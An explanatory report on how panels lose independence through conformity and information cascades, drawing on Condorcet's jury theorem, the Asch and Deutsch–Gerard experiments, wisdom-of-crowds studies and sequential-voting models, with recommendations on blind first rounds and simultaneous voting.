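# Independent judgment before group discussion as a defense against conformity cascades

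## What a panel is for and how it loses its independence

Independent judgment before group discussion requires each panel member to reach and record an answer before learning what any other member thinks. Organizations put a question to several people because they expect the group to be right more often than one person. That only works if the members make different mistakes. If members hear each other before answering, later answers can repeat earlier ones, and a nine-to-nothing vote may provide little more evidence than the first speaker's opinion.

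A conformity cascade is a run of agreement in which later judges follow earlier ones instead of their own evidence. The narrower term "information cascade" covers runs in which following is rational for each later judge. Conformity cascades can arise in any body that votes on a question with a right answer. Examples include the outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs, and overseer panels, in which people, AI models or both each give a verdict on an AI system's output or conduct.

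### Why several judges can beat one

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the result that now carries his name. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. In its modern form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, it has two conditions:

- Every judge has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and *p* is above one half.
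- The judges' successes are statistically independent, so learning that one judge got the case right does not change the probability that another did.

Under these conditions, a larger panel is more likely to reach a correct majority (comparing only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the panel grows.

The proof is mostly counting. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, works through the case of three voters who are each right two times in three. The chance that the first two are right and the third is wrong is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, so the chance of exactly two correct votes is 12/27. The chance of three correct votes is 8/27. The majority is therefore right with probability 20/27, compared with 18/27 for a single voter. This small gain comes only from counting votes,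 and multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the votes are independent.

For any odd number of judges *n*, the same reasoning gives

P(majority correct) = Σ C(*n*, *h*) × *p*^*h* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *h*), summed from *h* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *h* = *n*,

where *h* is the number of judges who are right and C(*n*, *h*) is the number of ways to pick *h* judges out of *n*.

If nine judges vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90.1% of the time (own arithmetic). That is the sum of the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes, which round to 17.2%, 26.7%, 26.7%, 15.6% and 4.0%. With three such judges the majority is right 78% of the time, and with twenty-five it is right 98% of the time. But if eight of the nine repeat whatever the first one says, the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as the first judge alone.

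The competence condition matters as much as the independence one. Nine independent judges who are each right only 40% of the time produce a correct majority in about 27% of cases, so the panel does worse than any one of its members. Unequal skill can also make a panel less accurate than its best member. If a judge who is right 90% of the time decides by majority vote with two who are right 60% of the time, the panel is right only 79% of the time (own arithmetic). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an open problem in committee design, because an extra member helps to outvote individual errors but may lower the average competence.

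### Two kinds of independence

A panel can be independent in two senses. It is procedurally independent if its members have not seen each other's answers, which an organizer can enforce by keeping them apart and sealing their ballots. It is statistically independent, in the sense used in Condorcet's theorem, if one member's error on a case doesn't change the probability that another member errs on it. An organizer can check for statistical independence only by looking at the members' track records on cases where somebody later learned the right answer.

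Reviewers can work separately and still make the same errors. Suppose nine reviewers never speak to each other but all read the same file. In 80% of cases the file is sound, and each reviewer is right 85% of the time. In the other 20% the file contains a misleading laboratory result, and each reviewer is right only 10% of the time. Overall, each reviewer is right 70% of the time, like the judges in the earlier example, but the majority is right in only about 80% of cases, compared with 90% if their errors were independent (own arithmetic). Adding reviewers will not help, because a larger panel is more likely to be right about the sound files but also more likely to be wrong about the misleading ones.

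Statisticians call the file a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a tempting mistake" to believe that votes must be statistically independent if they do not affect one another. It lists other common causes that secret ballots leave in place, including shared concepts, a shared method, and even heat or noise in the room. It also gives a revised theorem for panels whose evidence sometimes misleads, in which majority accuracy still rises with panel size, but toward a ceiling below certainty. If we set aside evidence that points neither way, that ceiling is the probability that the evidence points toward the truth, which is 80% for the nine reviewers.

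In the less familiar reverse case, people lose procedural independence but their errors stay statistically independent. Suppose two technicians test the same water sample with separate meters and call out their readings, each reporting what the meter shows regardless of what the other says. They are no longer procedurally independent because they have heard each other, but their errors are still statistically independent if the meters fail for unrelated reasons.

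Estlund goes further and describes a case in which the voters do defer to a leader. The leader, who does not vote (perhaps a chair who speaks first), is right in 80 cases out of 100. Two voters each agree with the leader in 60 cases, and each is right in 60. When the leader is right, both voters are right in 26 cases, one is right in 48 and neither is in 6. When the leader is wrong, both are right in 10 cases and both wrong in 10. Both are therefore right in 36 cases, exactly as expected if their votes were independent (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). In a comparison case where the voters give the leader's opinion no special weight, each is right only 55% of the time, so deference has made them more accurate without making their successes correlated.

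Estlund's example shows only that votes can stay independent despite an opinion leader, and it is rather contrived. When the leader is right, the two voters split more often than two people deciding separately would, and nothing in an ordinary meeting pushes followers to disagree in just the right proportion. Estlund claims only that opinion leaders do not easily rule independence "either in or out." *Are good leaders truly good?*, published in *Analysis* in 2023, argues the other side. It says that a leader can make voters' beliefs correlated, and that the theorem can fail precisely when the leader's opinions are reliable. The sensible default when setting up a panel is to expect that votes will be correlated if members can see each other's answers. Estlund's example is a reason to check the record before declaring a panel worthless because its members talked.

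### How another person's answer moves a judge

If a panelist hears a colleague say "30%" just before she estimates the chance that a bridge design will fail, her own estimate may move for three reasons.

Hearing a colleague's number can influence a panelist's own judgment in three ways. She may accept it because he may know something. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, call this informational influence, which they define as influence to accept what another person says "as evidence about reality." She may also prefer not to contradict him, whatever she privately believes. This is normative influence, or social pressure to conform with what others expect. Finally, the number can serve as an anchor, a starting point from which she adjusts too little, even if she neither respects the colleague nor wishes to please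 him.

All three look the same from the outside, because in each case the estimate drifts toward 30%. To distinguish pressure from information, an experimenter has to keep the other people's answers the same and change only who will see the reply.

The social psychologist Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, came close to doing this with a task that nobody should have needed help with. A student had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The other people in the room, usually seven to nine, were working with the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, they all gave the same wrong answer, off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The student answered aloud, next to last.

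Asch tested 123 male college students this way. They gave wrong answers in the majority's direction on 36.8% of the 12 trials. In a control group of 37 students, who wrote down their answers without knowing their neighbors', the figure was 0.7%. The 123 students varied widely. Twenty-nine never gave in, and six gave in every time.

In a smaller variation, 14 students arrived "late" and the experimenter had them write their answers while the others called theirs out. These students heard the same wrong answers, but the group would not hear their replies. The error rate fell to 12.5%. When the majority picked the most obviously wrong line, none of these students did.

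Going by these figures, announcing the answer aloud accounted for about two thirds of the majority's effect (own arithmetic). The remaining third should not be attributed entirely to participants treating the majority's answers as information. All but one of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers, so some pressure remained. Asch also thought the group too small for a conclusive statistical comparison with the main experiment. His interviews with students who had yielded in the main experiment also suggest a mixture of causes. Some reasoned that so many people were probably right. Others still saw the lines correctly but could not bear to oppose the group openly. A few went along without being aware of it.

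Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences. They gave 101 students at New York University Asch's line task twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory. The majority was wrong on 24 trials in total. Some students sat face to face with three accomplices and spoke their answers. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and watched lights that supposedly showed the choices of three fellow students. Students made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction face to face and 5.92 behind partitions.

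Errors fell by only about a sixth, whereas Asch's written answers had cut them by about two thirds. Part of the reason is that, as Deutsch and Gerard report, many students behind the partitions did not realize that the others could not identify them. The two designs also concealed different things. Asch's writers kept their answers from the group, while the students at the buttons believed that their choices lit up on everyone else's panel, so the group would see the dissent without knowing whose it was. Each of these conditions had only 13 or 14 people, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it does suggest that making answers anonymous gives less protection than hiding them from the group.

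Anonymity also did not always keep conformity low. In another condition, Deutsch and Gerard told the students behind the partitions that they were one of twenty groups, and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of Broadway tickets. This shared reward for accuracy raised errors to an average of 12.47 per student, more than half of the 24 trials. Seven of these 15 students mentioned, without prompting, that they felt obligated to the others, while none of the comparable students outside a group did. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the increase to normative pressure. The prize may also have had an informational influence, by making the others' answers seem more careful and therefore more trustworthy.

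Both experiments probably understate how much people copy on hard questions. Students in the New York experiment made more errors when they judged the lines from memory than when they could see them. In another variation, with 18 students, Asch found errors on 57% of trials when the lines differed by a quarter of an inch and on 26% when they differed by three quarters of an inch. A panel weighing a drug's side effects against its benefits has no evidence as clear as a line on a card.

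### Which remedy acts on which route

The most useful result for running a panel came when Deutsch and Gerard had some students write down their own answers before the others' answers appeared. Behind partitions, students who wrote on a sheet that they signed and handed in made an average of 1.38 errors, compared with 5.92 for those who wrote nothing. Face to face, the same step cut average errors from 7.08 to 2.52. Students behind partitions who wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after each trial still made an average of 3.90 errors.

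The erasable pad is the closest thing to evidence on anchoring in these experiments. No one else would see what the student had written, so there was little outside pressure to stand by it. Deutsch and Gerard say the pad kept the student from misremembering his first answer after he had seen the others', and that writing an answer down may itself make it feel less tentative. Either effect would weaken anchoring, though neither experiment measured it separately.

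A permanent record did much more to reduce conformity than an erasable one, which is a reason to collect first answers and keep them. But on a hard question, a recorded first answer can also tie a member to a mistake. This was rarely a problem in the line task, because the student's own first answer was almost always correct.

Three common remedies protect a panel's independence by acting on different routes of influence among its members. With anonymity, members see the answers without the names. In a simultaneous vote, all members commit their votes before any vote is revealed. In a blind round, which in this report takes place before discussion, every member answers without seeing anyone else's answer.

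| Remedy | Information in others' answers | Social pressure | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Leaves it | Weakens it | Leaves it |
| Simultaneous vote | Hides what others' votes reveal, but not what members said earlier | Leaves most of it if names appear afterward | Removes earlier votes as anchors, but not figures from the discussion |
| Blind round before discussion | Keeps it out of the first answer | Keeps the group's stated views from pressing on the first answer | Keeps others' answers from anchoring the first answer |

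Only the blind round acts on all three routes, and it protects only the first answer. Once discussion starts, all three can affect members' answers again. Members need some of this influence, because a colleague's information is often worth having, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the sharing of sources among the main benefits of deliberation.

Voting anonymously, simultaneously and before any discussion doesn't remove errors that the judges already share. Even if the nine reviewers with the misleading file voted this way, they would still be right only about 80% of the time. Their effective number of votes, meaning how many statistically independent votes would carry as much information as theirs, would still be well below nine. To raise it, the organizer has to change what the reviewers read or who is on the panel.

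## Whether members should see each other's estimates

Suppose the members of a panel have each estimated, without seeing one another's answers, how many patients in a thousand will suffer a side effect. The organizer can average these estimates, or she can show members one another's figures, without names or discussion, and ask them to answer again. The second estimates will almost certainly be closer together. Whether they will be more accurate depends partly on whether one judges the individual estimates or the panel's average.

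Much of the research on this question goes back to a Zurich experiment reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). The paper interprets the results using the diversity prediction theorem, an identity that links the members' errors to the error of their average estimate.

### Individual error, group error and diversity

The theorem uses three quantities:

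- Average individual error is the squared distance between each member's estimate and the truth, averaged over the members.
- Group error is the squared distance between the members' average estimate and the truth.
- Diversity is the variance of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from the group's own average.

The theorem states that

average individual error = group error + diversity.

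The proof takes one step. The difference between a member's estimate and the truth is the estimate's difference from the group's average plus that average's difference from the truth. If we square this sum and average it over all members, the cross term disappears, because differences from an average add up to zero.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three members first estimate 70, 90 and 130. The table shows what happens if their estimates then move closer together while the average stays at 96.7 (own arithmetic, rounded).

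| Estimates | Average individual error | Diversity | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 90, 130 | 633 | 622 | 11 |
| 85, 90, 115 | 183 | 172 | 11 |
| 95, 96, 99 | 14 | 3 | 11 |

The typical member is far more accurate in the last row than in the first, but the panel's average hasn't improved. The last row is also the most misleading for an outsider, because the three members have settled within four points of each other and the true value is outside their range.

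### The Zurich experiment

Lorenz and colleagues split 144 students at ETH Zurich into 12 sessions of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and typed their estimates into a computer. They answered six factual questions about Switzerland, including the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006. The researchers chose questions on which students could make an educated guess but were unlikely to know the answer.

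Each student answered each question five times in a row, under one of three conditions. In the control condition, students saw nobody else's answers. In the second condition, they saw the average of all 12 estimates from the previous round. In the third, they saw everyone's latest estimates and a chart of how each person's answers had changed. Every session used each condition for two of the six questions, which gave 24 group results per condition.

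The researchers paid students only for accuracy, and every round counted. An estimate within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, with smaller payments for estimates within 20% and 40%. Students learned the right answer only after the fifth round. They gained nothing by agreeing with or beating each other, which removed most of the social pressure that Asch's students had faced. If they changed their estimates, it was probably because they treated the others' numbers as information or anchored on them.

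Even in the first round, before anyone had seen any feedback, estimates were closer together in the two feedback conditions than in the control condition. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students who expected others to learn their estimates may have avoided extreme ones. If so, a blind round is a little less independent when members know that their colleagues will see the results.

To measure a group's accuracy, the researchers had to decide how to average its estimates. Many students got the order of magnitude wrong, and a few enormous guesses greatly raised the arithmetic mean. Switzerland had 198 murders in 2006, but the arithmetic mean of the first estimates was 838. The geometric mean, which is the average of the logarithms converted back into an ordinary number, was 174. It treats a guess ten times too high and a guess ten times too low as errors of equal size. For hypothetical guesses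 of 10, 100 and 1,000, the arithmetic mean is 370 and the geometric mean is 100.

Across all the questions, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than the individual first estimates in only 21.3% of cases. When the estimates were converted to logarithms, the figure was 77.1%, so Lorenz and colleagues measured diversity and group error on the logarithms, where the theorem also holds. The choice matters because, judged by the arithmetic mean, these groups had little advantage in accuracy to lose.

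Lorenz and colleagues report that when people saw each other's estimates, the diversity of those estimates fell sharply, but group error did not fall significantly. Both barely changed in the control condition.

Feedback also left the truth closer to the edge of the group's estimates. The researchers sorted each group's 12 estimates and scored how central the truth was, from 6 if it lay between the two middle estimates to 0 if it lay outside the whole range. Scores were about one point lower with feedback than without it, so a range around the middle had to include one more estimate at each end to contain the truth. The drop was larger when students saw only the average than when they saw everyone's estimates.

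Finally, students became more confident. They rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after the first and fifth estimates, and the ratings rose significantly more in the feedback conditions than in the control condition.

According to a footnote in the 2011 paper, group error fell slightly with feedback, especially when students saw the average, and the significance tests partly support this. Yet people often retell the study as showing that the groups became less accurate. National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* quotes the writer Jonah Lehrer's claim that "each round led to worse guesses." Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer also write in the introduction to *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) that the groups' deviation from the truth increased, even though Schweitzer was one of the original experimenters.

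When students in Zurich saw each other's estimates, the estimates grew more similar and the students grew more confident, but their average got little or no closer to the truth. This could mislead an outsider, because an official who receives 12 similar estimates from 12 confident people will normally take both the similarity and the confidence as signs that the estimates are reliable.

### Better members without a better panel

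Farrell (2011) soon objected, in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, that the students themselves had gained. As Rauhut and the other experimenters summarize the objection in *Reply to Farrell* (2011), seeing other people's answers improved individual estimates, which suggested that students also earned more and that their rising confidence came with real improvement.

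Rauhut and his co-authors accept that individuals improved and point out that the theorem predicts this. If group error stays constant while diversity falls, average individual error must fall too. On confidence, they note that students rated their certainty before learning what they had earned. They worry about a decision-maker who hears from a confident team whose opinions still differ somewhat and assumes that the truth must lie between those opinions. They call the result "collective tunnel vision."

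Farrell seems to have the stronger argument about confidence. A student who replaces a wild guess with something near the average of 12 people has good reason to feel more certain, whether or not she has seen her earnings. But her improvement is of little use to an organizer who already has the first estimates and can average them. In the table above, the three members became much more accurate by learning something the organizer could have calculated after the first round.

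Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, show that individual improvement is a weak test of whether the group has improved. They apply the theorem before and after members see each other's estimates and subtract the first result from the second. The change in average individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in diversity. Average individual error can therefore fall while group error rises, as long as diversity falls by more than group error rises.

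Suppose the true value is 100 and the members who estimated 70, 90 and 130 all settle on 76. Their average squared error falls from 633 to 576, so the typical member has improved by this measure, but the panel's average goes from about 3 points off to 24 (own arithmetic). Evidence that participants became more accurate therefore doesn't show that the panel did.

Pilgrim and Becker reanalyzed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, where a trial is one group answering one question. Estimates moved closer together in 90% of the trials. When people exchanged numerical estimates and all had the same number of connections, those who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even if their group's average got worse. The most accurate quarter of participants were also more likely to improve than not, although Pilgrim and Becker caution that such a coarse division may miss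 people with real expertise. They recommend managing communication carefully when a group has to reach one decision, but are less concerned about it when people talk and then decide separately.

### When the average itself improves

When members see each other's estimates, the panel's average can move toward the truth if those who know more keep their original answers. Suppose the truth is 100 and the first estimates are 70, 95 and 105, which average 90. After seeing the others, the member at 70 moves halfway to their average and answers 85, while the other two don't change their answers. The panel's average is now 95, half as far from the truth. The exchange revealed who was unsure enough to move, which a simple average of the first answers did not take into account.

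Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, looked for this effect in larger groups. Becker's doctoral thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), describes the study in detail. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and paid them according to the accuracy of their final estimates. Participants looked at a picture and estimated, for example, the calories in a meal or the number of candies in a jar. They answered once alone and then twice more after seeing the average estimate of the people connected to them.

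The researchers arranged these connections in two ways, with 40 people in each network. In the decentralized networks, everyone had the same number of connections. In the centralized ones, one randomly chosen person had many more connections than anyone else, so a large share of the group saw that person's answer. Control groups of 40 revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

Estimates in the decentralized networks became more accurate. The standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43%, and average individual error fell by 23%. The average distance between the group's mean and the truth fell from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations, and the median's distance fell from 0.76 to 0.67. In the control groups, neither the mean nor the median changed significantly, so a second chance to think does not explain the gains.

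Becker attributes the improvement in the mean to larger revisions by people who were further from the truth. The correlation between the size of someone's first error and the size of their revision was 0.41. Part of this correlation arises simply because inaccurate answers tend to be far from the neighbors' average, but it was still 0.25 after the researchers controlled for that distance. Groups in which the pattern was stronger improved more.

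The improvement in the median overstates what an organizer gains from feedback. After two rounds, the median was about as accurate as the mean of the first, blind estimates (an error of 0.67 against 0.69), which the organizer could have calculated without any feedback. The fall in the mean's error from 0.69 to 0.62 is better evidence that the exchange helped, but this reduction of about a tenth came with a much larger loss of spread.

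The centralized networks showed no reliable improvement. The group's mean and median estimates improved when the central person's initial estimate pulled the others toward the truth and got worse when it pulled them away. That initial estimate did not have to be accurate to help. If a group averages 90 and the truth is 100, a central person who answers 120 will still pull the others in the right direction.

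Pilgrim and Becker derive a formula that covers both kinds of network. It assumes that people revise by taking a weighted average of their own estimate and the estimates they see:

shift in the group's mean = *s* × *c* × *r*.

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the first estimates, and *c* measures how unequal the members' influence is. The correlation *r* is positive if people with high estimates have more influence and negative if people with low estimates do. If everyone is equally influential, *c* is zero and the mean does not change. The more unequal the influence, the further the mean can move, in either direction. Listing the chair's estimate first, under her name, would probably raise *c*, and the organizer will seldom know beforehand whether that will help.

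National Geographic describes one way to make a prominent answer reliably helpful, which is to show people the best guess anyone has made so far. When a researcher named King did this, the group's median estimate recovered after other kinds of feedback had made it less accurate. But King had to know the right answer to pick out the best guess, and an organizer who already knew the answer would not need a panel.

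Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a real improvement in group accuracy. This fits the slight fall in group error that Lorenz and colleagues mention in their footnote. But equal connections do not guarantee a better result. *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence* describes a simulation in which people connected at random became more accurate individually while their collective decision moved significantly away from the truth.

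### Where the estimates start

Mavrodiev and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad for a group in general. In their model of the Zurich experiment, two forces act on each simulated person's estimate *x*:

rate of change of *x* = α × (group's current average − *x*) + β × (own first estimate − *x*) + a little random noise.

The number α is the strength of social influence, and β is how strongly people hold to their first answer. People move toward the arithmetic mean, as in the condition where students saw the average, but the researchers judge the group by its geometric mean.

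This mismatch produces most of the results. In the earlier example, the guesses of 10, 100 and 1,000 have an arithmetic mean of 370. If everyone moves halfway to it, the new estimates are 190, 235 and 685. The arithmetic mean is still 370, but the geometric mean rises from 100 to about 313 (own calculation). This makes the geometric mean much more accurate if the truth is 300, but much less accurate if the truth is 100.

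Mavrodiev and colleagues simulated a group of 100 people from three starting points. When the group started far below the truth, it improved at almost every strength of influence. When it started slightly above the truth, it got worse. When it started slightly below, it improved with a little influence but overshot with more. They conclude that a group's starting accuracy and diversity determine whether influence helps. Diversity was the same in these three cases, though, so their results differed because of where the group started relative to the truth. The model may also explain the small gain in Zurich, where the geometric mean of the first estimates was below the truth on all six questions.

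The model leaves out the tendency Becker and colleagues measured, because its simulated people hold to their first answers equally firmly whether they are right or wrong. It is also hard to use in advance, because it requires knowing how far the panel is from the truth and in which direction, and an organizer who knew that could correct the answer herself. She can use the model only if the panel has a record on similar questions, such as a habit of guessing low.

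Someone who collects the first estimates can see the shape of their distribution without knowing the right answer. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments, including Lorenz's and Becker's, with 2,885 participants in total. For each question, it measured whether the first estimates looked more like a bell curve or had a long tail of very high guesses. Groups tended to be more accurate after interacting when the estimates had a long tail, but the average of the first estimates tended to be more accurate when they looked like a bell curve.

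When estimates are long-tailed, a few absurd guesses can ruin the arithmetic mean, and interaction gives the people who made them a chance to reconsider. But Almaatouq and colleagues judged every group by its arithmetic mean, which favors interaction, because a median or geometric mean of the first estimates would also have reduced the effect of those guesses. The researchers acknowledge that simply combining the first answers may sometimes be a "costless solution."

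The two reanalyses are also not separate confirmations, because all four experiments that Almaatouq and colleagues used are among the six that Pilgrim and Becker used.

### When to show estimates and when to hide them

Collect the first estimates blind in every case, and keep them. After that, the decision depends mainly on who will use the answers.

If an organization will combine the estimates into one figure, it should usually stop after the blind round. Showing members each other's estimates might improve the result modestly, but the organization would lose its best evidence of how much they disagree. If guesses may differ by a factor of ten or more, it should use the median or the geometric mean of the first answers. It should also ask anyone with a wildly different figure to check the units, since one of the Zurich students apparently confused meters with kilometers.

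The case for showing estimates is much stronger when members will then make separate decisions, as when doctors each treat their own patients. They benefit from moving closer to the group's average, and nobody will mistake their later agreement for independent evidence.

A second round may also help a panel that has to give one answer, if its members differ in how much they know and the less informed ones realize they know less. The organizer should then give every estimate equal prominence and leave off the names, so that the chair's number doesn't have outsized influence. The Zurich results favor showing all the estimates over showing only their average, at least for keeping the truth within the panel's range. If members do see an average, the arithmetic mean pulls skewed estimates upward, which helps only a panel that tends to guess low.

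These recommendations rest on studies in which students and online volunteers estimated quantities that nobody's safety depended on. Experts with a case file may have relevant information that they can't express as a number, which is a reason to let them exchange arguments as well as figures. In either case, the organizer should report the second-round answer together with the spread from the first. If nine members' blind estimates range from 5 to 60 cases per thousand, then narrow to between 20 and 25 after they see each other's figures, the organizer should publish 5 to 60 as the range of disagreement.

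## Voting in turn or all at once

When a panel has to choose between two answers, such as whether a drug is safe or unsafe, it has no average or spread to report, so outsiders judge the strength of its evidence by the vote count. The meaning of that count depends on whether the vote was simultaneous or sequential. In a sequential vote, members vote in turn, and each sees the votes already cast.

Two papers showed that voting in turn can mislead a panel even if nobody feels pressure to conform and everyone reasons correctly. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) model people who choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. In both models, people soon start to ignore their own evidence, because doing so gives each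 person the best chance of being right.

### How a cascade forms

Suppose nine members vote in turn on whether a drug is safe, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Each member has private evidence, which economists call a signal, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The signals are statistically independent, and everyone knows how accurate they are. Each member votes for the answer she thinks more likely.

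The first voter has only her own signal, so she votes for whatever it favors. If she votes "unsafe," everyone knows her signal was "unsafe."

The second voter has her own signal and the one she infers from the first vote. If both are "unsafe," she votes "unsafe." If hers is "safe," the two cancel out and she is indifferent. We assume for now that she then follows her own signal, so her vote, like the first, reveals her signal. Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Steering the Herd*, which also simulates such sequences with language models.

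If the first two voters disagreed, their signals cancel out and the third voter is in the same position as the first. But if both voted "unsafe," she will vote "unsafe" whatever her own signal is. Each "unsafe" signal multiplies the odds that the drug is unsafe by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so two "unsafe" votes make the odds 49 to 9. If her own signal is "safe," the odds fall to 7 to 3, which still means a 70% chance that the drug is unsafe.

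This starts an information cascade. The fourth voter knows that the third would have voted "unsafe" with either signal, so she learns nothing from the third vote. She has the same two "unsafe" votes to weigh against her own signal, and she votes "unsafe" too. Everyone after her reasons the same way.

Nine "unsafe" votes reached this way provide only two signals' worth of evidence, which makes the drug 84% likely to be unsafe. If nine members voted "unsafe" simultaneously, each on her own signal, the vote count would be the same, but the odds that the drug is unsafe would be about 2,050 to 1 (own arithmetic). In the sequential vote, the other seven members might all have had "safe" signals. The panel would then still vote unanimously for "unsafe," even though the nine signals together favored "safe" by about 69 to 1.

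### How often the panel ends up wrong

We can calculate how often a cascade settles on the wrong answer by taking the votes in pairs. Two matching votes start a cascade, while a split pair returns the panel to where it began. The result depends on what an indifferent voter does. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' worked example, she tosses a coin, which makes her vote a less reliable guide to her signal.

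| What happens | Indifferent voter follows her own signal | Indifferent voter tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Both votes right, cascade starts | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | 49% + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 59.5% |
| Both votes wrong, cascade starts | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 9% + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5% |
| Votes split, next pair starts afresh | 42% | 21% |
| Share of long sequences ending in a wrong cascade | 9/58 = 15.5% | 19.5/79 = 24.7% |

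The last row leaves out the split pairs, because they only postpone the outcome. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, give a formula that covers both rules. If signals are right with probability *q*, and an indifferent voter follows her own signal with probability β, then

P(wrong cascade) = (1 − *q*)(1 − β*q*) / (1 − 2β*q*(1 − *q*)).

The coin toss corresponds to β = ½.

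These figures already apply almost exactly to a panel of nine voting in turn. Its majority is wrong 16.0% of the time if indifferent members follow their own signals and 24.7% of the time if they toss coins (own arithmetic). If the same nine people vote simultaneously, their judgments are independent, as in the earlier calculation, and their majority is wrong only 9.9% of the time. Nine people voting in turn are therefore about as accurate as five voting simultaneously if indifferent members follow their own signals, and less accurate than three if they toss coins.

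More accurate signals reduce the number of wrong cascades, but voting in turn still produces more errors than voting all at once. If signals were right 90% of the time, sequences with coin tosses would end in a wrong cascade 6% of the time, while nine simultaneous votes would produce a wrong majority in fewer than one in a thousand panels (own arithmetic).

Individual members, however, benefit from voting in turn. When indifferent members follow their own signals, the average vote in the nine-member panel is right 79% of the time, compared with 70% in a simultaneous vote (own arithmetic). As with numerical estimates, members can become more accurate while the panel becomes less so. A member who joins the run improves her own chance of being right, but her vote no longer reveals her signal to those who vote after her, a harm Banerjee calls a "herd externality."

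### A slight lean at the start

Banerjee illustrates the problem with two restaurants, A and B. Before anyone arrives, A has a 51% chance of being better. A hundred people then choose in turn, and 99 of them have signals favoring B. The one whose signal favors A happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, which leaves her with the original 51%, so she also goes to A. Since she would have done so with either signal, the third person learns nothing from her choice, and all 100 people end up at A.

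Here a single choice was enough to start the cascade, because the small initial advantage broke the tie. The same could happen on a panel if a staff memo slightly favored one answer before the first vote. With signals that are right 70% of the time, a 51% starting chance for one answer raises the share of wrong cascades from 15.5% to about 24%, even though the memo's hint is correct slightly more often than not (own arithmetic). Bikhchandani and colleagues prove more generally that releasing weak public information before the first decision can leave some people worse off. In a simultaneous vote, a lean that small would not change anyone's vote, and the majority would still be wrong 9.9% of the time.

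### What happened in the laboratory

Real people may not do these calculations, so economists tested the model experimentally. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), six people in each sequence took turns guessing aloud which of two urns was hidden from them. Before guessing, each person saw a private draw from the hidden urn, which pointed to the right answer two times in three. They earned money if they guessed correctly.

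Goeree and colleagues later measured how long the cascades in that experiment lasted. In 64% of the 45 sequences, the first cascade continued through the sixth guess, and in 27% at least one cascade broke. Participants whose own draw contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore confirmed that cascades form readily among people with no reason to please each other, but these cascades were weaker than the theory predicts.

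Six guesses leave little time for a cascade to break and recover, so Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) used much longer sequences in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*. According to the 2004 working paper, students at Caltech and UCLA guessed in groups of 20 or 40. Their draws pointed to the right answer either five times in nine or six times in nine, and they earned $1.00 for a right guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. The standard theory predicts that nearly every sequence will settle into one cascade that lasts to the end. All 322 sequences had at least one cascade, but the first one lasted to the end in only 25.

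In 84% of cascade breaks, the person's own draw contradicted the cascade, so the break gave later participants real information. Goeree and colleagues estimate that participants treated their own draw as if it were worth about two and a half draws. Overweighting her own draw makes a person's guess less accurate than it could be, but the group learns more because her guess reveals what she saw.

The next cascade was right in about 21% of cases after a wrong cascade broke, and wrong in fewer than 6% after a right one broke. Over time this difference moves groups toward the truth. It protects a panel of nine less, because almost four in five broken wrong cascades re-formed on the same answer. A reversal also takes at least six votes, two to start the first cascade and four more to establish the opposite one.

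If a voting record shows that seven members in turn voted "unsafe" and the eighth voted "safe," the eighth vote probably carries more information than any of the five just before it. The eighth member had seen the earlier votes and still had strong enough evidence, or enough faith in her evidence, to go against them.

Participants in an urn experiment also have an advantage over panel members, because they know exactly how reliable their evidence is. Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, studied people deciding which of two answers to a question was correct. The experiment had two conditions, in which people either answered in turn and saw earlier answers or answered independently.

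The appendix compares the two conditions on 25 questions. In the first four sessions listed, independent voters reached a correct majority on 24, 24, 21 and 22 questions, while people voting in turn did so on 21, 17, 19 and 21. Adding these up gives 91 correct majorities out of 100 for independent voting and 78 for voting in turn. The two conditions tied in one later session, but Frey and van de Rijt report that independent voting produced more correct majorities in every other session.

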